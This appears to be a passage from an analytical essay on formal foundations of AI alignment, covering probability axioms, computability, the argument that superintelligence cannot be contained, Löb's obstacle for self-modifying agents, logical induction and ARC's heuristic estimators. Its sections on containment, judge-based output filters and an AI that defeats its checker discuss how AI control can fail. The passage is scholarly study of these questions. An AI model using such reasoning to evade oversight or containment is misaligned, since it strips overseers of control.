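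Joyce therefore listed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, rather than relying on the Brier score alone. He proved that for any such measure and any credences that break the axioms, some probability function is closer to the truth in every possible case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, people who make such arguments now most commonly assume a *strictly proper* measure, one by which anyone with probabilistic credences expects her own credences to do better than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain error is not. If someone with credence 0.7 in rain announces p, her expected plain error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which keeps falling as p rises to 1, so she minimizes it by announcing 1. Her expected squared error, 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², is smallest at p = 0.7.

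A sceptic can object that strict propriety gives probability functions special protection from the start. A defender can reply that strict propriety assumes only that probabilistic credences are sometimes reasonable, and that the theorem then excludes the others. This seems a fair answer, though someone with non-probabilistic credences may wonder why hers get no such protection. Pruss thinks that someone whose way of valuing bets already protects her from Dutch books also has three plausible replies to the accuracy arguments.

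Joyce's theorem also covers only finitely many propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main article on probability reports that Michael Nielsen extended a related argument to larger sets in 2023, with different conditions on the measure. Easwaran notes that Joyce does not connect a person's credences to her actions. The monk now has a reason to correct his credences, but anyone who has to act on hers needs a further argument for using them to calculate expected utilities.

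### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many thoughtful people do not find the resulting rules agreeable. In one version, which Econport hosts as an online game, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather have $100 if the next ball is red than $100 if it is black. Many of the same people would also rather have $100 if the ball is black or yellow than $100 if it is red or yellow.

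No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red to black means that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which says that a result two acts share should not affect the choice between them. The second question differs from the first only in that both bets also pay on yellow.

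Ellsberg claimed that many reasonable people neither tend to follow Savage's postulates here *nor wish to*. A defender of Savage can call their choices a mistake, since people do make mistakes about probability, but Ellsberg held that the choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule. People know the chance of red is 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and they prefer the bet they know more about.

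One objection to them is that a person could avoid the uncertainty if yellow were also on offer in the first question. She could toss a coin and bet on black if it landed heads and on yellow if it landed tails. She would then win with probability 1/2 × 60/90 = 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as if she had bet on red. But this doesn't show that she was wrong to dislike the uncertainty when yellow was not on offer.

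Many theorists have responded by representing a person's opinion with a *set* of probability functions rather than a single one, an approach known as imprecise probability. For the urn, the set contains every function with P(red) = 1/3 and P(black) between 0 and 2/3. One rule for choosing, max-min expected utility, values each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set.

| Bet of $100 on | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
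|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When bets are ranked by their lowest probability of winning, red beats black and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow", which is the pattern Ellsberg described. *A Variation on Ellsberg* applies the same model to an extended version of the experiment. Ranking by the lowest probability is very cautious, since it gives a bet on black zero value, however many black balls there might be. Other rules for sets of probabilities are less cautious.

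Imprecise credences also conflict with the assumptions of the earlier arguments. The betting analysis assumes one price at which a person would both buy and sell a bet, but someone who values bets by their worst case will pay nothing for the bet on black and will not sell it for less than two thirds of the prize. Cox and Joyce both assume a single number for each proposition. Savage derives that number, but his derivation needs the sure-thing principle, the postulate that Ellsberg's subjects reject.

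### Why the axioms won acceptance

The four arguments have different weaknesses. Joyce's theorem does not involve bets, so Pruss's way of valuing bets does not undermine it. The Dutch book argument does not use a measure of inaccuracy, so it avoids the fault in Joyce's argument, and it applies to two propositions as easily as to infinitely many, so it avoids the fault in Cox's. Someone who denies that credences should be probabilities therefore needs a separate objection to each argument, and it would be quite a coincidence if four unrelated mistakes led to the same three axioms.

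This is the kind of support Levins meant by independent lies, and as with his models, the independence is only partial. The arguments all arrive at one number per proposition, and they all require certainty about every truth of logic, which no real person has. Their agreement is good evidence that if a rational person's opinion comes in single numbers, those numbers should obey the axioms, but much weaker evidence that it should come in single numbers. The imprecise alternative, which represents her opinion with a set of probability functions, still keeps most of Kolmogorov's work because every function in the set obeys his axioms.

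Probability also had a long record of use before anyone offered these arguments. The calculus relates the chance of a single event to what happens over many trials, and people can check the results. For a fair coin, the probability that between 40% and 60% of tosses land heads is about 66% for 10 tosses and about 96% for 100. Gamblers and insurers had staked money on such calculations for generations before Ramsey wrote about credences in 1926. If the results had kept turning out wrong, people would have doubted any proof that rational people must obey the calculus.

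## Computability, and undecidability theorems about AI

The theory of computation has replaced an informal concept with an exact one even more successfully than probability theory has. The informal concept is an *effective method*, a procedure that a person could follow mechanically, such as long multiplication. It has finite instructions, gives an answer after finitely many steps, and requires no insight and no tools beyond pencil and paper. Thousands of people worked as "computers", carrying out such procedures by hand, before electronic machines replaced them.

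One can show that an effective method exists by writing it down, without defining exactly what counts as an effective method. Showing that none exists requires such a definition, because the proof has to rule out every possible method. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula is provable in a basic system of logic, and they expected one to be found. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that there isn't one, and to do so each had to say exactly what effective methods can do.

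### Turing's analysis of a human computer

Turing imagined a clerk calculating on squared paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists the limits he gave her. She can use only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. She can see only a limited number of squares at once and move her attention only a limited distance at a time. Her next action depends only on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. Her work splits into elementary steps that each change at most one symbol.

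A *Turing machine* is a simpler device with the same limits. It has an endless tape of squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table determines, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. For example, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number can start at the last digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps.

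Turing argued that such a machine can do anything the clerk can, though it may need many small steps to do what she does in one. If only finitely many of her states of mind matter, however rich they are, a finite table can list what she does in each state on seeing each possible pattern of symbols, and the machine can follow that table. Kurt Gödel later objected that a mind constantly develops, so the number of its states may have no limit. That may be true of a mathematician, but a clerk is no longer working mechanically if her next step depends on such development.

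The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate every function that an effective method can. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a machine's table by hand. The thesis is about what people can calculate by rote, and it leaves open whether some exotic physical device could calculate more. That question matters little for present AI systems, which run on digital computers.

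### Agreement between definitions

Church had offered two other definitions of computability. One used the lambda calculus, in which calculation consists of repeatedly substituting expressions into each other. The other used recursive functions, which include functions defined from their own earlier values, such as n! = n × (n − 1)!. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that these definitions define the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly those functions. Every later attempt at a general definition has led to the same class.

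This agreement is a different kind of evidence from a uniqueness theorem, because the equivalence proofs assume nothing about what an effective method must be like. They show only that the definitions are either all right or all wrong. The inference that they are all right is inductive. If people who started from substitution, from arithmetic and from a clerk calculating by hand had all missed the intended concept, they would probably have missed it in different ways.

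The logician Georg Kreisel questioned the argument from agreement, asking "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, also call the argument weak. Gödel thought Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and accepted it only after he saw Turing's analysis, which starts from the concept itself.

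An early definition of computability left out some computable functions. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute if it always fixes the number of repetitions of a loop before starting the loop. They seemed to include every computable function until Ackermann described one outside the class in 1928. There is also a short proof that such functions exist. All the programs of this kind that turn one number into another can be listed as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable, since we can find g(5), for example, by running the fifth program on 5 and adding 1. But g is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at n.

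The same argument fails against Turing machines. Some machines on a complete list never finish, so a clerk calculating g(n) might wait forever, and no effective method can remove those machines from the list. This gives some reassurance that the current definition will not fail as the earlier one did.

### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Kreisel had a more direct way to connect an informal concept to an exact one, which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces to a paper of 1967. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets it out in general form. Let I be the informal concept, and find two exact concepts, S and N, such that:

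1. Everything that is S is clearly I.
2. Everything that is I is clearly N.
3. It is a theorem that everything that is N is S.

The first two steps place I between S and N. The third shows that S and N cover the same things, so I must cover them too. Usually the third step fails. For example, every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but many men over five feet are not over seven.

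Kreisel's own example was logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid because of its form if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This is vague about which reinterpretations count. For S, Kreisel used having a proof in a standard system of logic, since each rule of the system clearly preserves truth. For N, he used having no counterexample among the natural numbers. For example, the argument "all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C" is invalid on anyone's view, because its premises are true and its conclusion false when A means "multiple of 4", B means "even" and C means "equal to 2". The third step follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any argument of this kind with no counterexample among the natural numbers has a proof.

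Smith applies the method to the Church–Turing thesis in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010). S is the condition that a function is recursive. For N, he uses a very generous definition of an algorithm from Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii. The workspace can be a network of cells of almost any shape that grows and rearranges itself during the work, and a single step may rewrite a patch as large as a galaxy. The only restrictions are that there are finitely many symbols and instructions, and fixed limits on how much of the workspace one step affects and how far attention can jump. Smith argues that a procedure without such limits would need a clerk with unlimited powers of attention. N can include steps no clerk could perform, because it only has to avoid excluding real algorithms. The third step can then be proved by coding each stage of the work as a number and showing that the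 resulting function is recursive.

Whether this proves the thesis is disputed. Bringsjord defends its unprovability in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory* (2016), the mathematician Timothy Chow objects that placing an informal concept between two exact ones is not mathematics. Smith answers that mathematicians already accept proofs about the informal concept, such as the proof that g is computable. The disagreement seems largely about the word "proof". Either way, the argument relies on two one-way claims, which are easier to judge than the claim that two concepts coincide.

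As Smith acknowledges, the squeezing argument works only once people have settled on step-by-step procedures for an agent of fixed ability with unlimited time and paper. It can't work on the everyday idea of what "can be computed", which leaves open who does the computing, how long they have and which laws of nature apply.

### Proving the thesis from axioms

Dershowitz and Gurevich instead state four postulates about algorithms:

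1. An algorithm moves from state to state in separate steps.
2. Its states are mathematical structures, and the names of the objects in them make no difference.
3. A fixed, finite description determines every step, so no step depends on an unlimited amount of data.
4. It starts with nothing but its input and basic operations such as arithmetic.

The third postulate prevents an algorithm from checking every number in a single step to see whether any solves an equation. The fourth prevents it from starting with a table of answers that nobody could have calculated. Together, the postulates imply that every function on the natural numbers computed by an algorithm satisfying them is recursive.

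The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theorem does not mention effective methods, so it supports the thesis only if the postulates describe them correctly, which is another unproved thesis. This is true, but the proof still helps, as a uniqueness theorem does, because anyone who thinks some effective method computes a non-recursive function now has to say which postulate it violates. The postulates cover only classical algorithms, and Dershowitz and Gurevich say they are not enough for interactive and distributed computing. Turing considered a closely related thesis to be "something between a theorem and a definition".

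### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

The best-known result of this theory is that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. If a program H always gave the correct answer, someone could write a program D that takes the code of any program p, runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program gives the correct answer for every instance. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, no effective method of any kind solves the halting problem.

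Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, apply this result to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They ask for a procedure Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D. They assume that the programming language includes an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes finite time. Given any Turing machine T and input I, consider this program:

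1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans().

The program reaches the second line only if T halts on I, so it harms people exactly when T halts. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

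The proof is valid, and it uses the notion of computation that Turing's analysis supports so well. The doubts are about the words "harm" and "containment", and about which programs the theorem covers. If we replace HarmHumans() with an instruction to print "hello", the same proof shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it prints "hello". Programmers can still easily write programs that never print it.

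An impossibility result about a formal condition applies to the informal property only if the property requires that condition, and this definition of containment is too strict to pass that test. Most people would say that a guard who stops every harmful program has contained them, even if he also stops some harmless ones. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that runs a checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong about this AI. But a checker that may also answer "don't know" can give that answer here, and its operators can then refuse to run the program, which prevents any harm from it even though it might have behaved well.

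Control also doesn't always require prediction. A guard could let the two-line program run and block HarmHumans() if the program ever reaches it, without knowing in advance whether T halts. This is easy only because the harmful step is labeled. Real emails and chemical recipes carry no such label, and a guard may be unable to tell whether a particular one will hurt someone. That is a serious problem for containment, but it doesn't come from the halting problem.

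### Restricting the class of programs

A class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers all of them, but many of the questions may still be easy. For example, anyone can see from its code that a program that counts down from ten and stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a related undecidable problem about "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. By their account, only about 40 machines with five working states remained unsettled in 2016, and people believed these would run forever but could not prove it.

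They also assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine. This makes some, but not all, questions about it undecidable. For example, if a program simulates whatever Turing machine a user enters and displays "finished" when the simulation ends, no procedure can determine, for every input, whether the message will appear. But if the program has no instruction for deleting files and no way to acquire one, it will never delete a file. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's theorems and the halting problem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Anyone making such an argument needs to show that the unpredictable behaviour includes the behaviour people care about.

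Alfonseca and colleagues also cite *Rice's theorem*, and state it as the claim that any property which some programs have and others lack is undecidable. Melo and colleagues explain that the theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, not properties of its code, such as its length. Engineers can therefore require a feature of the code that is easy to check and guarantees the behaviour they want, and reject every program without it.

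Alfonseca and colleagues knew of such methods, which engineers use in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They reply that restricted programs cannot help contain a superintelligence. They expect it to have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and they expect people to want it for problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right that such a system would be too complicated to verify, but this is a prediction about engineering that they do not prove. They also acknowledge that people confidently use phones every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

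Melo and colleagues accept that the general problem is undecidable and propose building AI systems only from parts with proven properties. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, but with only 300 bits there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed reply that the judge accepts.

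A language model may never produce the marker that ends its answer, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, so it needs its own limit, and Melo and colleagues suggest an overall step counter. They say that guaranteed halting makes other properties, including alignment, decidable, but stress that it does not make a system aligned.

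If inputs can be of any length, knowing that a program always halts is not enough to decide whether it ever gives a bad output. Take any Turing machine T and write a program that, on input n, runs T for n steps and outputs "bad" if T has stopped by then and "good" if it has not. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "bad" for some n exactly when T eventually halts, and no general procedure can decide whether T halts. The guarantee therefore also requires a limit on the length of the input, which the neural network in their example has.

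A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs without outside input, one can decide whether it halts by waiting until it stops or repeats a state, so the halting theorem does not strictly apply to it. Melo and colleagues point out that this helps little in practice, since a million bits already allow 2^1,000,000 states. The obstacle to checking real machines is the amount of computation required.

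Their proposal also assumes that the judge is a program that always gives the right answer. This is reasonable when the judge only has to check that a number lies between 0 and 1, as in their example of a network that reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat. It is much less reasonable for harm, which can depend on who reads an output and what they do with it. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. Even a judge that is right about each output on its own can miss harm that builds up over several, since two messages can together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone, like the radio signal and the electricity meter in the earlier example.

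## Logical models of trust and of uncertainty about mathematics

Logic also limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, ran into this limit when they tried to formalise trust between an AI system and its successors. An AI that can rewrite its own code, or build another AI to replace it, should do so only if the new version will be safe. But if the new version is more intelligent, the old one can't predict everything it will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares look for ways to reason reliably about future versions that are far more intelligent than the reasoner.

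### Trust as proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Building a successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

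Let S(b) mean "action b is safe", and let □P mean "T proves P". The successor follows the same rule as its builder, so it will do b only if □S(b). The builder can establish this by reading the successor's code. To conclude that b is safe, it also needs

□S(b) → S(b),

or "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". It needs this for every action the successor might take, because it doesn't know which one the successor will choose.

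This seems a modest thing to ask of a system whose proofs the agent already relies on. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any sentence P:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it can prove P. Suppose b is the action of flooding a populated valley. If T proved □S(b) → S(b), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that flooding the valley is safe. An agent that could prove this implication for every action could therefore prove every action safe. If the agent instead proves S(b) separately for each action its successor might take, it has to do the successor's reasoning itself.

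The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, it also proves □L, the statement that T proves L, and from these two it proves P. T can formalize this argument, so it proves that □L implies □P. If T also proves □P → P, then it proves that □L implies P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore P.

One way round the theorem is to give the builder stronger axioms than its successor. If the builder uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. That successor then needs its own successor to use a weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such extra axioms, each stating that everything the system below it proves is true, can approve ten generations, each with weaker axioms than the one before. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the general problem as being unable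 to rule out a successor's bad decisions unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent. But a machine that is supposed to improve itself should build more intelligent successors. MIRI summarizes the obstacle as preventing an agent from justifying "even obviously safe rewrites".

Weaker forms of self-trust can cause the opposite problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and each day it can either do so or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. If it trusts tomorrow's version to make sure the button gets pressed, waiting is as good as pressing. Every version reasons this way, so none of them ever presses the button.

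### Whether the obstacle is about trust

Löb's theorem is true, but it limits trust only if trust requires proof, and in ordinary life it doesn't. For example, a surgeon schedules an operation for next week without proving that she will make good decisions during it.

The best reason for wanting proofs anyway is that small risks add up. If an AI makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, about a thousand changes will corrupt them on average. Ordinary judgement is rarely reliable enough to vet that many changes. But an agent can often prove a successor safe without relying on the successor's own proofs. If the successor's code can only set a valve between 0 and 5, and every setting in that range is safe, its reasons for choosing a setting don't matter. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a system's changes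 to itself should have to come with proofs, so that engineers can prove properties of the whole system even though it changes. Löb's theorem causes trouble when the only reason to think an action safe is that the successor will have proved it safe.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The proof of Löb's theorem depends on the fact that whatever follows from provable claims is itself provable. But a claim that follows from others that are each at least 90% likely can be less than 90% likely. If A and "if A, then B" are each 90% likely, B may be only 80% likely.

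Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preference instead of proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world where results depend only on what the agent does, not how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decisions to trust.

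An agent that makes each choice separately can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it would do better if it could rewrite itself to press green both times. The theorems about such agents therefore assume that these coordination failures do not occur. The most realistic theorem also allows each modification to change only one choice. It requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of its best future action before knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

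So Löb's obstacle does come from modelling trust as proof, but the difficulty of judging decisions one can't foresee remains, and the new approach deals with it by assumption. The new definition also has a problem as a model of trust. An agent that greatly overrates its future decisions doesn't want to change them, so it counts as trusting itself however bad those decisions are. A safety argument also has to show that the trust is deserved.

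### Logical omniscience

The axioms of probability require *logical omniscience*, or certainty about every truth of logic and mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic mathematics, so 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it. Under the axioms, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the claim is false, its probability must be 0.

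A probability of 1/10 seems much more sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. But a bookmaker who has calculated it can make a sure profit from her, so she is irrational by the standard of the Dutch book argument. Unlike uncertainty about a coin toss, her uncertainty could be removed by thinking for longer. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. One response is to require probabilities to be consistent with an implication only once somebody has proved it, but this does not settle what the probabilities should be before then.

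### Prices on mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of $0.75 on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day. A slow process publishes theorems, for example by releasing on day n every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

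A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. Its strategy for day n must be computable in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, so each day the holdings have a value for every case that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market, and a sequence of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

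Suppose the market always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.30, although about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader starts with $1 and waits for each digit's result before trading on the next. For every dollar it has, it sells half a share, which brings in 15 cents, and it owes 50 cents if the digit is a 7. Its wealth is therefore multiplied by 1.15 when the digit is not a 7 and by 0.65 when it is. Over ten digits with one 7, its wealth grows by a factor of 1.15⁹ × 0.65, or about 2.3. The trader can never lose more than its first dollar, and its profit has no limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

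Traders must also respond to prices continuously, without sudden jumps. This matters for a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth buying; otherwise it is false and they are worth selling. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would buy or sell at every price. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling as the price rises must reach a price at which it does neither.

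Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor. For any one trader, they can find prices at which it makes no trades. They combine all the polynomial-time traders into one trader, adding more of them each day, and set the prices so that this combined trader cannot profit without limit.

The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books in two respects. It covers only bets that an efficient procedure can find, so a reasoner can meet it and still lose to a bookmaker who knows a distant digit of π. It also allows finite losses, so a trader may make a guaranteed profit of a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as the trader's profits eventually stop growing.

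### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a logical inductor approach limits that obey the laws of probability, with a limit of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. The prices also come to reflect many patterns before the proofs appear. For example, a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input, and the prices of those two claims come to add up to at most about 1 before anyone has run the program. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 10% as n grows.

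They also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that it will give a sentence more than 80% probability on some later day, then it gives that sentence at least about 80% today, for late enough days. This resembles the principle □P → P, with high probability in place of proof. It avoids Löb's theorem and the related paradoxes because it holds only approximately and treats the 80% threshold as slightly blurred. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". This is trust in beliefs, and a logical inductor makes no decisions, so the theorem does not show when an agent should build a successor.

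"Logical Induction" (2016) lists 17 desiderata for reasoning about mathematics, most of them from earlier work. Its criterion and algorithm were developed in response to only two of these, that the method be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice. The criterion turned out to imply formal versions of ten others, including calibration, self-trust, and avoiding extreme beliefs that have no basis in proof. This supports the criterion more than if each property had been written into the definition, but it does not prove that no other criterion would do as well. Garrabrant and colleagues limited the traders to polynomial time partly for convenience, and a stricter limit would give a cruder but faster logical inductor.

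Their algorithm fails three of the remaining five. It is inefficient, and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. It also violates Haim Gaifman's condition that belief in a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances confirmed. No computable method can satisfy this condition and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit, so no formalism could have met the whole list. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether the algorithm meets the last two, which are giving sensible answers about impossible situations, such as Fermat's Last Theorem being false, and giving a new theory credit for explaining evidence that people already had.

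### What the limit leaves open

Most of these guarantees concern what happens eventually. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days are replaced with arbitrary ones, such as 1 for "1 + 1 = 3", the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. A record of a system's past beliefs, however long, therefore cannot show whether the system meets the criterion, and the next belief of a system that does meet it may still be absurd.

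Demski and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered using logical induction in a theory of trust. Their agents act on what they would have wanted to commit to in advance, but a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". Demski and Martín Soto had earlier added conditions to deal with such problems, but did not prove a theorem about trust.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Logical induction fits the concept of good mathematical reasoning quite well for a reasoner with unlimited time. It applies poorly to an AI system that has to act soon, because the theorems give no useful bound on how long the good behaviour takes to appear.

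### Heuristic estimators

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another non-profit, began with the properties it wanted and then looked for an algorithm that satisfied them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from mathematicians' informal practice of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 1 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 cases. But one of them is always even, so the estimate should fall to zero. For n and n + 2, which are either both odd or both even, similar corrections raise the estimate to about one in 145. Such reasoning gives an estimate of 8,248 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2, and the actual count is 8,169. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

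A *heuristic estimator* is an algorithm G that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π and returns an estimate G(X|π). Unlike a proof, such an argument can be overturned by a later one. The estimator should be linear, meaning that its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates. It should also respect proofs, so if π proves that X is at least 5, the estimate must be at least 5. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates 10 now, its prediction of its own estimate after seeing another argument should also be 10.

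Christiano and colleagues found one simple candidate inadequate and left open whether any estimator accepts the intuitively good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. The Alignment Research Center's later *Research update* still describes a heuristic estimator as a "hypothetical algorithm", and nobody appears to have found one that meets all the desiderata. Gaifman's condition shows that desiderata can each seem reasonable and still conflict, so the list alone is no evidence that such an algorithm exists.

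The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants heuristic estimators because testing an AI system on random inputs misses rare behaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to estimate from the model's internal structure how often it would do something catastrophic, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

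The plan depends on the structure containing something to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without losing information. A circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them randomly, about a thousand of their outputs should also end in ten zeros, and it would be an outrageous coincidence if none did. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such outputs, whatever its size, has a fairly short explanation that a fast checker would accept, while almost no random circuit has such an explanation.

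Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that the principle does not require a reason for every surprising fact. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. He also says ARC would abandon the conjecture if random circuits often had the property, because it would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

ARC has since changed what it requires of an estimator. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued that explaining a large model requires dividing limited effort among the many things to be explained, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply there reports that ARC no longer thinks it needs to solve that problem. ARC has replaced the single estimator with a family G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton introduces the matching sampling principle, which holds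 that an estimator that analyses a network's structure should be able to do as well as running the network on random inputs with a similar amount of computation. He offers it as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside.

Researchers can test this standard by comparing an estimator's errors with those of sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems involving averages of random products. But one version of the principle concerns average-case performance, so an estimator could meet it and still fail on a trained network that behaves badly only in rare circumstances, which is the case ARC most wants to handle.

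## Expected utility as a model of having goals

Logical induction models a reasoner's beliefs but not its goals. The usual formal model of having goals is expected utility maximisation, and many arguments about AI risk rely on it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), when researchers worry that an AI system will deceive people or learn the wrong goal in training, they typically describe the problem as a mismatch between the system's utility function and the intended one. This description assumes that the system has a utility function.

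### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

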